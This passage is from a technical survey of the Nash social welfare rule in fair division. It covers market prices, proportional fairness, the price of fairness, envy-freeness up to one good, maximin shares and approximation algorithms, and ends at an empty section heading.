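The optimal utilities are unique, because averaging two optimal allocations with different utilities would give a higher sum of logarithms than either. The prices are then unique too. The allocation may not be, since two agents with identical tastes can often swap parts of their bundles without changing either agent's utility. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2018), in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency*, note that an algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time, unlike the problem with indivisible goods.

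They also describe a real case close to this market. In the early 1990s the Czech government wanted to distribute state-owned firms fairly among its citizens and to learn what the firms were worth. It sold each participant 1,000 vouchers for 1,000 crowns (about $35, or a fifth of the average monthly salary), which they used to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. More than 90% of those eligible took part. Cole and colleagues argue that the Nash allocation suits such a sale very well because it provides both a fair division and market prices.

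### Chocolate and vanilla

Alice and George share a cake that is part chocolate and part vanilla. Alice values all the chocolate at 9 and all the vanilla at 1, while George values them at 6 and 4. Each therefore values the whole cake at 10.

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives each part to whoever values it more, so Alice gets the chocolate and George gets the vanilla. Alice's utility is 9 and George's is 4. George envies Alice because he values her share at 6, and his own share is worth less than half of the whole cake to him.

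To raise the product, move some chocolate to George. If Alice keeps a fraction $x$ of it, the product is

$$9x \cdot \bigl(6(1-x) + 4\bigr) = 9x(10 - 6x),$$

which is largest at $x = 5/6$. Alice's utility is then 7.5 and George's is 5. Continuing to $x = 2/3$ would equalize their utilities at 6 and maximize the minimum.

| Objective | Alice's share of the chocolate | Alice's utility | George's utility | Sum | Product |
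|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 |
| Product | 5/6 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Minimum | 2/3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |

Giving Alice 5/6 of the chocolate is optimal among all divisions, including those that give her some vanilla, because Alice and George would each buy their own share at these prices with a budget of 1. Chocolate costs $9/7.5 = 1.2$ and vanilla costs $4/5 = 0.8$, for a total of 2, which equals the combined budgets. Alice gets 7.5 units of value per unit of money from chocolate and only 1.25 from vanilla, so she spends her whole budget on chocolate and gets 5/6 of it. George gets 5 units of value per unit of money from either. He spends 0.8 on the vanilla and his remaining 0.2 on the last sixth of the chocolate. He values Alice's share at 5, the same as his own, so he does not envy her, but he would if she got any more of the chocolate.

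If we multiply Alice's values by 10, she values the chocolate at 90 and the vanilla at 10. Maximizing the sum of utilities then gives her the entire cake, for a total of 100, and George gets nothing. The Nash allocation does not change, because the product of utilities is ten times larger for every allocation. The prices do not change either, because Alice's value for the chocolate and her utility both rise tenfold, which leaves their ratio at 1.2.

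As with the radio, nobody gains by exaggerating all of their values, but George, for example, can gain by misreporting how much he values chocolate relative to vanilla. Cole and colleagues' Partial Allocation mechanism starts from the same allocation but withholds part of each agent's bundle so that nobody gains by lying.

### Proportional fairness

The proof of the $1/n$ guarantee for the radio showed that if the agents switch from the Nash utilities $u_i$ to any other feasible utilities $u_i'$, the ratios $u_i'/u_i$ add up to at most $n$. In the market, each ratio is at most what the agent's new bundle costs, and all the goods together cost $n$. Subtracting 1 for each agent gives the inequality that engineers know as proportional fairness:

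$$\sum_i \frac{u_i' - u_i}{u_i} \le 0.$$

Therefore, no change from the Nash division can make the agents' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses. Moving from the Nash division of the cake to the one with the largest sum of utilities raises Alice's utility by 20% and lowers George's by 20%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. The product still falls from 37.5 to 36, because $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$.

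The name comes from research on computer networks. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) traces the first use of the idea in telecommunications to 1991 and the term to Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control for communication networks*. Many senders share a network's links, and no planner knows what everyone is sending. Kelly and colleagues studied schemes in which each sender raises its rate steadily and cuts it in proportion to its current rate when links become congested. They proved that the rates are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. Rates stop changing when the steady increase balances the cut, which equals the sender's rate multiplied by a congestion price. If all senders increase at the same pace, rate times price is then the same for everyone, as though each had an equal budget to spend on capacity, much like in the budget calculation above.

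Consider two links in a row, each with capacity 1. One sender needs both links, and two others each need a different one. If the long-distance sender transmits at rate $y$, the others can each transmit at $1 - y$, and the product of the three rates is $y(1-y)^2$. This is the same function as for the three agents at 0, 0 and 1 on the line, so the long-distance sender gets 1/3 and the others get 2/3 each. Each link has a price of 3/2 per unit of traffic. The long-distance sender pays for two links but sends half as much traffic, so it spends the same as each of the others. Maximizing total traffic would instead give the long-distance sender a rate of 0.

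Any allocation that satisfies the inequality also maximizes the product. The inequality means that the average of the ratios $u_i'/u_i$ is at most 1, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so no other allocation can have a larger product. The converse needs conditions on the set of achievable utilities, and *Harm Ratio* (2024) proves that it holds when the set is compact and upper convex. Compactness ensures that a best outcome exists. There would be none if an agent could have any fraction of a good but not all of it. Upper convexity means, roughly, that for any average of two achievable outcomes, some achievable outcome is at least as good for everyone.

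The second condition fails when goods are indivisible. Suppose one agent values three goods at 1, 1 and 0, and another values them at 0, 1.5 and 2. Only the middle good is contested. If the first agent gets it, the utilities are $(2, 2)$. If the second agent gets it, they are $(1, 3.5)$. The first outcome has the larger product, 4 against 3.5, but switching to the second lowers the first agent's utility by 50% and raises the second agent's by 75%. Switching back raises the first agent's utility by 100% and lowers the second agent's by 43%, so neither outcome is proportionally fair. If the agents could split the middle good, giving a third of it to the second agent would satisfy the inequality.

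Diminishing returns cause fewer problems. *Harm Ratio* notes that the result also covers concave utilities, where each extra piece of a good may be worth less than the last. But the link with equal budgets can fail, because the calculation showing that everyone spends 1 assumes additive values. For example, two people might share a uniform cake, with her utility equal to her share $x$ and his equal to the square root of his share. The product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ is largest when she gets two thirds, so he envies her. His utility is $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$, which is still at least half of his maximum. The $1/n$ guarantee therefore holds for utility, even though he gets less than half of the cake.

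### How much total utility the Nash rule can cost

In the cake example, the Nash allocation's sum was 0.5 below the maximum of 13, a loss of about 4%. In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis asked how large this loss can get. They named it the price of fairness and measured it as a fraction of the largest possible sum. Other authors divide the largest sum by the sum under the fair rule, which gives a number of at least 1, like an approximation ratio.

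How close the Nash rule comes to the largest possible sum of utilities depends on how one scales them. Bertsimas and his coauthors first considered the case where the most that any agent could get is 1, which for additive values means that everyone values the full set of goods at 1. They showed that with $n$ agents, the Nash rule then achieves at least $(2\sqrt n - 1)/n$ of the largest sum.

The proof, adapted here from the one in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, needs only proportional fairness and the $1/n$ guarantee. Let $u_i$ be the Nash utilities, let $u_i^*$ be the utilities with the largest sum, and call that sum $S$. Split the Nash total in two:

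$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_i u_i^* u_i + \sum_i (1 - u_i^*)\,u_i.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $S^2 \le \left(\sum_i u_i^*/u_i\right)\left(\sum_i u_i^* u_i\right)$. Proportional fairness caps the first factor at $n$, so the first part of the Nash total is at least $S^2/n$. The second part is at least $(n - S)/n$, because every $u_i$ is at least $1/n$. Adding the two and dividing by $S$ gives

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i}{S} \ge \frac{1}{n}\left(S + \frac{n}{S} - 1\right) \ge \frac{2\sqrt n - 1}{n},$$

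where the last step holds because $S + n/S$ is smallest at $S = \sqrt n$. As a ratio, the worst case is $n/(2\sqrt n - 1)$, or roughly $\sqrt n/2$ for large groups.

A group of 100 agents with 10 goods can reach this bound. Ten of the agents are specialists, who each value a different good at 1. The other 90 value every good at 1/10. Giving each specialist the good they want produces a total value of 10. Under the Nash rule each good costs 10, so each agent's budget of 1 buys a tenth of a good. That is worth 0.1 to a specialist and 0.01 to anyone else, for a total of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, which is 81% less than the group could have had.

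Other fairness criteria also reduce total utility. A proportional division must give each of the 90 generalists at least 1/100 of their total value, which takes at least nine of the ten goods, so its total utility is at most 1.9. More generally, *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) reports that the worst-case ratios for envy-freeness and for proportionality in cake-cutting also grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Maximizing the minimum utility does worse in the example, giving each of the 100 agents 1/91, for a total of about 1.1.

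Losses are much smaller in small groups. When $n$ isn't a perfect square, the bound slightly overstates the largest possible loss. Reaching it would require one agent to receive part of the maximum utility in the sum-maximizing allocation, and that agent's Nash utility would have to equal both $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the largest possible loss is 6.7% for two agents, not the 8.6% given by the earlier formula, 16.7% for three, 25% for four and 44% for nine. Cole and colleagues also found the two-agent figure, as a guarantee that the Nash rule keeps at least $(2+\sqrt3)/4 \approx 0.933$ of the largest sum. The worst case for two agents resembles the cake example. Alice cares only about chocolate, which she values at 10, and George values chocolate at about 7.3 and vanilla at about 2.7. The Nash rule then gives a total of 11.8, when 12.7 is possible.

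### Unequal scales and indivisible goods

If agents' values are not rescaled to a common scale, the loss can be far larger. Each agent gets at least $1/n$ of the most that agent could have, so the Nash total is at least $1/n$ of the largest possible sum, but it can come arbitrarily close to that bound. Suppose all $n$ agents want the same cake, and one values it at a million while the others value it at 1. The Nash rule gives everyone an equal slice and loses nearly $(n-1)/n$ of the possible total. With Alice's values multiplied by 10, it lost 20 out of 100. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the loss is largest in cases like this, where one agent could gain a great deal and all the others very little. This larger bound is the relevant one when utilities already have a common unit, as when a hospital counts years of healthy life or an aviation authority counts minutes of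 delay.

Indivisibility increases the Nash rule's worst-case loss of total utility, even when every agent values the full set of goods at 1. Under that assumption, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) show in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that the worst-case ratio of the maximum total utility to the Nash rule's total grows in proportion to $n$, not $\sqrt n$. Their example has $n$ agents and $n$ goods. Agent 1 wants only good 1. Each later agent $i$ values good $i - 1$ at $1 - \varepsilon$ and good $i$ at a tiny $\varepsilon$. Giving agents 2 to $n$ their favourites produces a total of nearly $n - 1$ but leaves agent 1 with zero utility. The Nash rule instead gives each agent $i$ good $i$, because no other allocation gives everyone positive utility. Agents 2 to $n$ then get only $\varepsilon$ each, and the total is barely more than 1.

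If the goods were divisible, agents 1 and 2 could split good 1 and the others could keep their favourites. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, almost none of the total would be lost.

The ratio can't exceed $n$, because no agent's utility is above 1 and Bei and colleagues prove that the Nash total is always at least 1. If the total were less than 1, every agent would value someone else's bundle more than its owner does. Some agents would then form a cycle in which each values the next agent's bundle more than that agent does, and passing the bundles around the cycle would improve on the Nash allocation. For two agents, the worst-case ratio is between $27/23 \approx 1.17$ and 1.25, well above the 1.07 for divisible goods.

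Some fair allocations of indivisible goods lose less total utility. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if removing one good from an envied bundle ends the envy. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* shows that the ratio grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$ if the planner picks the EF1 allocation with the largest total utility. Celine and colleagues also point to 2026 work in which a related rule, maximum harmonic welfare, has advantages over the Nash rule in total utility.

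## Indivisible goods and envy up to one good

When two people want the same painting, one gets it and the other is envious. In the market of the previous section, agents avoided this by buying fractions of contested goods. When goods are indivisible, an envy-free allocation may not exist, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). The allocation with the largest product of utilities always satisfies EF1 when valuations are additive.

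### One good's worth of envy

Formally, an allocation is EF1 if, for any two agents $i$ and $j$, either $A_j$ is empty or it contains a good $g$ such that

$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}).$$

With a single painting this always holds, because nothing is left to envy once the painting is gone.

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Spliddit, a free website that divides goods among people who each spread 1,000 points over them. In January 2016, a man who had inherited furniture to share with his brothers tried the site's demo with three people and five equally valuable goods. The demo gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others, and he asked why. That allocation is not EF1, because a person with one good would still envy the person with three after one of the three was removed. Giving out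 two, two and one is EF1. It also has a larger product of utilities (4 instead of 3, counting each good as 1), and in May the site switched to maximizing that product.

EF1 alone is easy to achieve if the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. From agent $i$'s first pick onward, each good that $i$ takes is worth at least as much to $i$ as the good that any other agent takes next. Only goods taken before $i$'s first turn can cause envy, and no agent has more than one of those. But taking turns can be wasteful. Suppose one agent values a piano at 5 and three chairs at 3 each, and another values the piano at 5 and the chairs at 1 each. If the first agent starts, it gets the piano and a chair, worth 8, and the other gets two chairs, worth 2. Both would be better off if the first agent took all the chairs, worth 9, and the second took the piano, worth 5.

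Maximizing the sum of utilities is never wasteful in this way, but it can violate EF1 with only two agents and three goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The sum of utilities is largest, at 12, when agent 1 gets goods 1 and 2 and agent 2 gets good 3. Agent 2 then has a utility of 2 and values each of agent 1's goods at 4, so agent 2 would still envy agent 1 if one of those goods were removed. Moving one of them to agent 2 lowers the sum to 11 but raises the product from 20 to 30 and leaves nobody envious. Maximizing the minimum utility can also violate EF1, though the example Caragiannis and colleagues give uses three agents and four goods.

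They first hoped to solve the divisible problem and then give each good to one of the agents who had received part of it, but this can fail whichever of those agents gets each good. In their example, three agents share one large good and thirty small ones, ten of each of three kinds. The divisible solution gives each agent all ten of one kind and splits the large good three ways. Agents 1 and 2 each value their own ten small goods at 10 and agent 3's at 13, and their pieces of the large good make up the difference. When the large good goes to a single agent, at least one of these two gets none of it. That agent values agent 3's small goods at 11.7 even after one is removed, which is still more than the 10 it has.

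### Moving one good

Caragiannis and colleagues proved, in work first presented in 2016, that maximizing the product over indivisible goods avoids all of these failures. With additive valuations, every allocation the maximum Nash welfare rule can choose is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. If the product is positive, efficiency follows by the same argument as for divisible goods.

To prove EF1, suppose that agent $i$ would still envy agent $j$ no matter which one good is removed from $j$'s bundle. Then moving some good from $j$ to $i$ raises the product of utilities, so the allocation could not have been optimal. Let $a = u_i(A_i)$ and $b = u_j(A_j)$ be the agents' utilities for their own bundles, and let $c = u_i(A_j)$ be $i$'s utility for $j$'s bundle.

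Among the goods in $A_j$ that $i$ values, choose the good $g$ with the smallest ratio $u_j(g)/u_i(g)$, which costs $j$ the least for each unit that $i$ gains. Let $s = u_i(g)$ be the gain and $t = u_j(g)$ the loss. The smallest ratio for a single good can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so $t/s \le b/c$. And since $i$ would still envy $j$ without $g$, we have $a < c - s$, or $a + s < c$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

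$$\frac{t}{s}\,(a + s) < b, \quad\text{so}\quad t(a+s) < bs.$$

After the transfer, the product of the two utilities is

$$(a+s)(b-t) = ab + bs - t(a+s) > ab,$$

while everyone else's utility is the same as before. In the three-good example, $a = 2$, $b = 10$, $s = 4$ and $t = 5$, and the product rises from 20 to 30.

The argument uses only transfers of one good, so an allocation is EF1 whenever its product is positive and no such transfer can raise it, even if a larger rearrangement could. Such an allocation may not be Pareto efficient, though.

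Maximizing the product alone does not guarantee EF1 when some agent must get nothing. With three people and two goods, every product is zero, so the rule could give both goods to one person. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use the modified rule mentioned earlier, which first finds a largest group of agents who can all have positive utility. If several groups tie, any of them will do. Agents outside the chosen group get nothing, but they cannot envy a member by more than one good. If an outsider did, the member could keep one good it values and give up another that the outsider values, so more agents would have positive utility.

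### The maximin share

EF1 offers little protection when one good is worth more than everything else an agent has. Suppose three heirs are dividing two houses, which they all value at 3 each, and three paintings, which they all value at 1 each. If two heirs get a house each and the third gets all the paintings, every heir's share is worth 3. If two heirs get a house and a painting each and the third gets only a painting, the allocation is also EF1 and Pareto efficient, but the third heir's share is worth 1.

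An agent's maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and then receiving the worst of them. Here it is 3 for each heir. With additive valuations, EF1 and Pareto efficiency together guarantee only $1/n$ of this share. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the Nash rule guarantees

$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{4n - 3}}$$

of it, which is 0.618 for two agents, 1/2 for three, 1/3 for seven and about 0.1 for a hundred.

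The bound comes from two possible transfers from another agent $j$ to agent $i$. Scale $i$'s values so that its utility is 1. Let $x$ be $i$'s value for the good it values most in $j$'s bundle, $r$ its value for the rest of that bundle, and $f$ the fraction of $j$'s utility that comes from that good. Moving this good to $i$ can't raise the product of utilities, so $(1+x)(1-f) \le 1$, and therefore $f \ge x/(1+x)$. Moving the rest of the bundle instead can't raise it either, so $(1+r)f \le 1$. Together these give $r \le 1/x$, and EF1 gives $r \le 1$.

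Now let $\beta$ be agent $i$'s maximin share. If $\beta \le 1$, the agent already has its full share. Otherwise, suppose first that no good is worth more than $\beta$ to it. Then it values each of the other $n-1$ bundles at no more than $\beta + 1/\beta$. Since it could divide the goods into $n$ bundles worth at least $\beta$ each,

$$n\beta \le 1 + (n-1)\left(\beta + \frac{1}{\beta}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad \beta \le 1 + \frac{n-1}{\beta}.$$

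Solving for $\beta$ gives $\beta \le (1 + \sqrt{4n-3})/2$, and the guarantee is the reciprocal of this bound. The same inequality holds when some goods are worth more than $\beta$, because setting aside one such good removes at most one of the $n$ bundles from the count.

No better bound is possible. For three agents, let agent 1 value one good at 1, two large goods at 2 each and two small ones at 1/2 each. Agents 2 and 3 each want only one large good and one small good, a different pair for each, which they value at 2 and 1. If they get their pairs, agent 1 has a utility of 1 and the product is $1 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 9$. Moving a large good to agent 1 gives $3 \cdot 1 \cdot 3$ and moving a small one gives $1.5 \cdot 2 \cdot 3$, which are also 9, so this allocation is optimal. But agent 1 could have divided the goods into three bundles worth 2 each. (Lowering its values for the large and small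 goods very slightly breaks the ties.)

The guarantee is weak for large groups. No rule can always give everyone a full maximin share, but *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) reports that algorithms designed to approximate that share now reach 7/9 of it for any number of agents. The Nash rule does much better in practice than in its worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues ran it on 1,281 divisions from Spliddit, with two to ten people each and about three on average. Everyone got a full maximin share in more than 95% of the divisions, and nobody got less than 3/4 of theirs.

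### Why other welfare functions fail

Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, showed that maximum Nash welfare is the only rule that guarantees EF1 among those that maximize a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ with $f$ increasing and differentiable. This family includes all the power means. Even with two agents, $f$ must be the logarithm, up to constants that don't affect the choice of allocation.

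The proof uses $2k$ identical goods and one odd one. Agent 1 values the identical goods at $y$ each and the odd one at nothing, while agent 2 values them at $z$ each and the odd one at slightly less than $z$. The rule gives the odd good to agent 2, who is the only one who wants it, and EF1 then forces an equal split of the others. So the rule must not prefer to move one more good to agent 1. In the limit, as the odd good's value approaches $z$, this means that

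$$f((k+1)y) - f(ky) \le f((k+1)z) - f(kz).$$

Since $y$ and $z$ are arbitrary, the reverse must hold too. Going from $k$ goods to $k+1$ must therefore add the same amount to the total, whatever each good is worth, and only the logarithm has this property for every $k$. Nash assumed that an agent's unit of utility should not matter. Here this follows from EF1, which compares bundles only on each agent's own scale.

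*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) drops the assumption that the welfare function is a sum and allows any function of the agents' utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive. The product is still the only such function that guarantees EF1 whenever all agents can have positive utility at once. The function need not be symmetric across agents, so the theorem also rules out weighted products such as $u_1^2 u_2$.

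A rule that fails EF1 can fail it by many goods. Suppose there are 101 identical goods, which one agent values at 1 each and another at 100 each. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of the agents' utilities gives 1 good to the first agent and 100 to the second, who would have to lose 99 of them before the first stopped being envious. Maximizing the minimum utility gives 100 goods to the first agent and 1 to the second. Maximizing the product of utilities splits the goods 50 to 51. With more goods, the first two rules produce larger gaps.

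In October 2026 Celine and colleagues proved that this happens to every welfare function except the product. They weakened EF1 to envy-freeness up to $k$ goods, and then to proportionality up to $k$ goods, which requires only that each agent would have at least $1/n$ of their value for all the goods after adding some $k$ goods to their bundle. For any fixed $k$ and any number of agents, only the product guarantees either condition, even if all goods are identical.

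Their proof makes the $k$ goods negligible. For any positive utilities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it considers $nL$ identical goods, each worth $x_i/L$ to agent $i$. Every agent must get at least $L - k$ of them, so as $L$ grows the utilities approach $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The rule must therefore rank these utilities at least as high as any others that the same goods could provide, which are those with $\sum_i y_i/x_i = n$. One such alternative multiplies one agent's utility by $1 + \varepsilon$ and another's by $1 - \varepsilon$. Repeating tiny steps of this kind, in both directions, shows that multiplying one utility by any positive factor and dividing another by the same factor can't change the welfare, so welfare depends only on the product of the utilities.

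These theorems cover only rules that maximize a function of utilities, and Suksompong points out that other procedures also produce allocations that are EF1 and Pareto efficient. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, found that maximizing any of several other sums $\sum_i f(u_i)$ also guarantees EF1 when all utilities are integers. One of these rules is maximum harmonic welfare, which scores a utility of $u$ as $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/u$. Spliddit's users report whole points, so these rules would guarantee EF1 there too.

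In general, EF1 implies little about the product. If agent 1 values two goods equally and agent 2 wants only the second, giving both to agent 1 is EF1 but has a product of zero. When all agents have the same additive valuation, however, every EF1 allocation has a geometric mean of utilities within a factor of $e^{1/e} \approx 1.44$ of the maximum. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of agents, this factor approaches 1 as each good becomes small relative to an agent's average share.

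### Goods that partly replace each other

The Nash rule can violate EF1 when valuations are submodular, meaning that a good adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. For example, a second umbrella is usually worth less than the first. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, two agents share four goods, and each agent benefits only from the best two in its bundle. Agent 1 values the goods at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The Nash rule gives the first two goods to agent 1 and the other two to agent 2, which yields the largest product of utilities, $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. Agent 2 has a utility of 2 but would get 2.5 from agent 1's bundle even after either good was removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

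Agent 2's envy is smaller if we count only what agent 1's bundle would add to agent 2's own. If one of agent 1's goods is removed, the remaining good would raise agent 2's utility from 2 to 3.5. This gain of 1.5 is less than the 2 that agent 2 already has. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Nash rule always satisfies this marginal version of EF1 for submodular valuations. Andersen, Caragiannis and colleagues derived proportionality up to one good from this result in *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025), provided that extra goods never lower an agent's utility. In the example, all four goods together are worth 5 to agent 2, so its proportional share is 2.5, and one more good would raise its utility above that, to 3.5.

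For years, it was an open question whether another rule could achieve both EF1 and Pareto efficiency for submodular valuations. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) cites two papers from 2026 showing that, for some submodular valuations, no allocation has both properties.

For slightly more general valuations, even proportionality up to one good can conflict with efficiency. Andersen and colleagues consider three agents and seven goods. Each agent values one or two goods at 2, and a larger bundle at the number of goods in it. An agent with a single good would still have only 2 after receiving another, which is less than the proportional share of 7/3. Everyone therefore needs at least two goods, so the split must be three, two and two. But a split of five, one and one raises the first agent's utility from 3 to 5 and leaves the others at 2.

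### Stricter limits on envy

EF1 lets an envious agent discount the most valuable good in the other bundle. EFX is stricter and requires the envy to disappear whichever good is removed. The Nash rule can violate EFX by any margin, even with additive valuations. In an example adapted from Lin and colleagues, agent 1 values three goods at 100, 1 and 0.001, and agent 2 values them at 100, 0.001 and 1. The product of utilities is largest when each agent gets the good it values at 1 and one of them also gets the first good. If agent 1 gets the first good, agent 2 has a utility of 1 but values agent 1's bundle at 100 even after the second good is removed.

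Another strict condition applies the maximin share to pairs. Agent $i$ imagines pooling its goods with agent $j$'s, dividing them into two bundles and getting the worse one. The Nash rule guarantees 0.618 of this pairwise share. The two-agent bound applies because the Nash allocation also maximizes the product of utilities for any two agents over the goods they hold. Lin and colleagues cite 2026 results showing that for some additive valuations no allocation gives everyone the full pairwise share.

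Much stronger guarantees hold when each good can have only two values, as when people mark goods as "nice to have" or "important". The table shows what fraction of each condition the Nash rule guarantees, using results that Lin and colleagues proved or collected. For EFX, a fraction of 2/3 means that each agent's utility is at least 2/3 of its value for any other agent's bundle after any one good is removed from that bundle. None of these fractions can be improved.

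| Possible values of a good | EFX | Pairwise share | Maximin share in every subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0 | 0.618 | $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ |
| Two, which may differ between agents | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The same two for everyone | 1 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| The same two, one a whole multiple of the other | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The 6/7 comes from an example with six goods. Agent 1 values two of them at 1.5 each and the other four at 1 each, while agent 2 values all six at 1 each. The Nash rule gives agent 1 the two better goods, worth 3 to it, although agent 1 could have divided the six into two bundles worth 3.5 each. If the two values are 0 and 1, the Nash rule fully meets all three conditions with suitable tie-breaking. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that the rule can also be made to ensure that no agent gains by lying.

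Lin and colleagues show that for every $p \le 1$ other than 0 (Nash welfare), maximizing the power mean guarantees no positive fraction of any of the three conditions across all two-valued cases. They show this with identical goods that two agents value on different scales, as in the example with 101 goods.

According to *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026), it was still unknown in June 2026 whether an EFX allocation always exists when valuations are additive. Researchers had proved that one exists for up to three agents, and for larger groups with at most three different valuations among them. They had also found submodular valuations for which no EFX allocation exists.

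## Computing a good allocation of indivisible goods

When valuations are additive, an algorithm can maximize the sum of utilities in one pass by giving each good to whoever values it most, but maximizing the product is NP-hard even for two agents with the same values. If the goods are worth $T$ in total and one agent gets goods worth $x$, the product is $x(T - x)$, which reaches $T^2/4$ only if the goods can be split into two sets of equal value. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a standard NP-hard problem.

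Allocating goods well is easier when all agents value them identically, and a planner can then get very close to the optimum. One way is to hand out the goods from most to least valuable, each time to the agent whose goods are worth the least so far. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2018), in *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare*, proved an approximation ratio of 1.061 for a greedy algorithm of this kind. This ratio, like the others in this line of work, is for the geometric mean of the agents' values. For any chosen fraction, Inoue and Kobayashi (2022), in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that falls short of the optimal geometric mean by at most that fraction of the most valuable good's value.

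### Large goods cause the trouble

A natural approach is to solve the Eisenberg–Gale program as if the goods were divisible, then give each good to one of the agents sharing it. However, the optimum with divisible goods can be much higher than the optimum with whole goods. Suppose two agents both value one good at 10,000 and another at 1. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent 5,000.5. With whole goods, the best option gives one agent 10,000 and the other 1, for a geometric mean of 100. The divisible optimum is about 50 times as high, and raising the value of the first good increases this ratio without limit.

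A relaxation is an easier version of a problem with some constraints dropped. Its integrality gap is the largest factor, over all inputs, by which its optimum differs from the true optimum. Approximation algorithms usually get their guarantees by comparing their output with the optimum of a relaxation, because the true optimum is unknown. Such a guarantee can't be better than the integrality gap.

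When goods are small, a fractional allocation can be rounded to whole goods with little loss of utility. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical lemma that shows this for additive valuations. Suppose a line connects each agent to each good it has a share of. If the lines form a cycle, shifting shares around the cycle can remove a line without making anyone worse off. Once no cycles remain, the lines form trees. One agent in each tree is chosen as the root, and each good goes to the adjacent agent closer to the root. Each agent then loses at most its share of one good. So if no agent shares a good worth more than 1% of that agent's utility, every agent can keep at least 99% of its utility.

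### A cap on spending

In 2015 Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis found a relaxation that handles large goods by changing the market behind the Eisenberg–Gale program. Each agent still has a budget of 1 and buys the goods that offer it the best value for money, but the agents together may spend at most 1 on any one good, the most a single owner could pay.

In the two-agent example, the agents would like to spend nearly all of their combined budget of 2 on the large good, but the cap forces them to spend half the budget on the small good. The market balances when the large good costs 10,000 and the small one costs 1, at which point both offer the same value for money. Most of the large good goes unsold at that price, but only the prices matter.

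These prices limit how large the product of utilities can be. If we rescale each agent's values so that a unit of money buys at most one unit of value, no bundle is worth more to anyone than its price. If $k$ goods cost more than 1, the agents spend 1 on each of them and the remaining $n - k$ on the other goods, which therefore cost $n - k$ in total. At best, $k$ agents get one expensive good each and the other $n - k$ agents each get a utility of 1. The product of utilities therefore can't exceed the product of the $k$ high prices. In the example, this bound is 10,000, which equals the optimum.

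Cole and Gkatzelis used this market to assign whole goods and obtained the first constant approximation ratio, about 2.889, according to Feng and Li's *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (2024). In 2017, they and five coauthors lowered the ratio to 2 with a sharper analysis.

In 2018 Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish reached an approximation factor of $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ with an algorithm that never splits a good. It starts from the allocation with the largest sum of utilities and sets each good's price to its owner's value for it. It then moves goods from agents with expensive bundles to agents with cheap ones, raising some prices so that agents hold only goods that give them the best value for money. It stops when the prices satisfy a version of EF1, meaning that no bundle costs noticeably more than another once some good is removed from it.

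After the same rescaling as before, every bundle is worth exactly its price to its owner and at most its price to anyone else. If all agents valued goods at their prices, the allocation would give them the same utilities, and the maximum product of utilities would be at least as large as the true maximum. As with the identical valuations of the previous section, EF1 would put the geometric mean of the utilities within a factor of $e^{1/e}$ of its maximum under these valuations, and therefore within the same factor of its true maximum.

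An example shows where the factor $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ comes from. Suppose three agents value two large goods at a million each and 300 small goods at 1 each. Nash welfare is highest when two agents get a large good each and the third gets all the small goods. Giving each agent 100 small goods, and two of them a large good too, is also EF1, because the third agent's envy of either one ends when that agent's large good is removed. But the third agent's utility is now 100 instead of 300, while the other two gain almost nothing, so the geometric mean falls by a factor of about $3^{1/3} \approx 1.442$. More generally, if a fraction $x$ of the agents get no large good, the factor is $(1/x)^x$, which reaches its maximum of $e^{1/e}$ at $x = 1/e \approx 0.37$.

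The capped market has an integrality gap of $e^{1/e}$ too, so going lower required a different relaxation.

### Choosing among whole bundles

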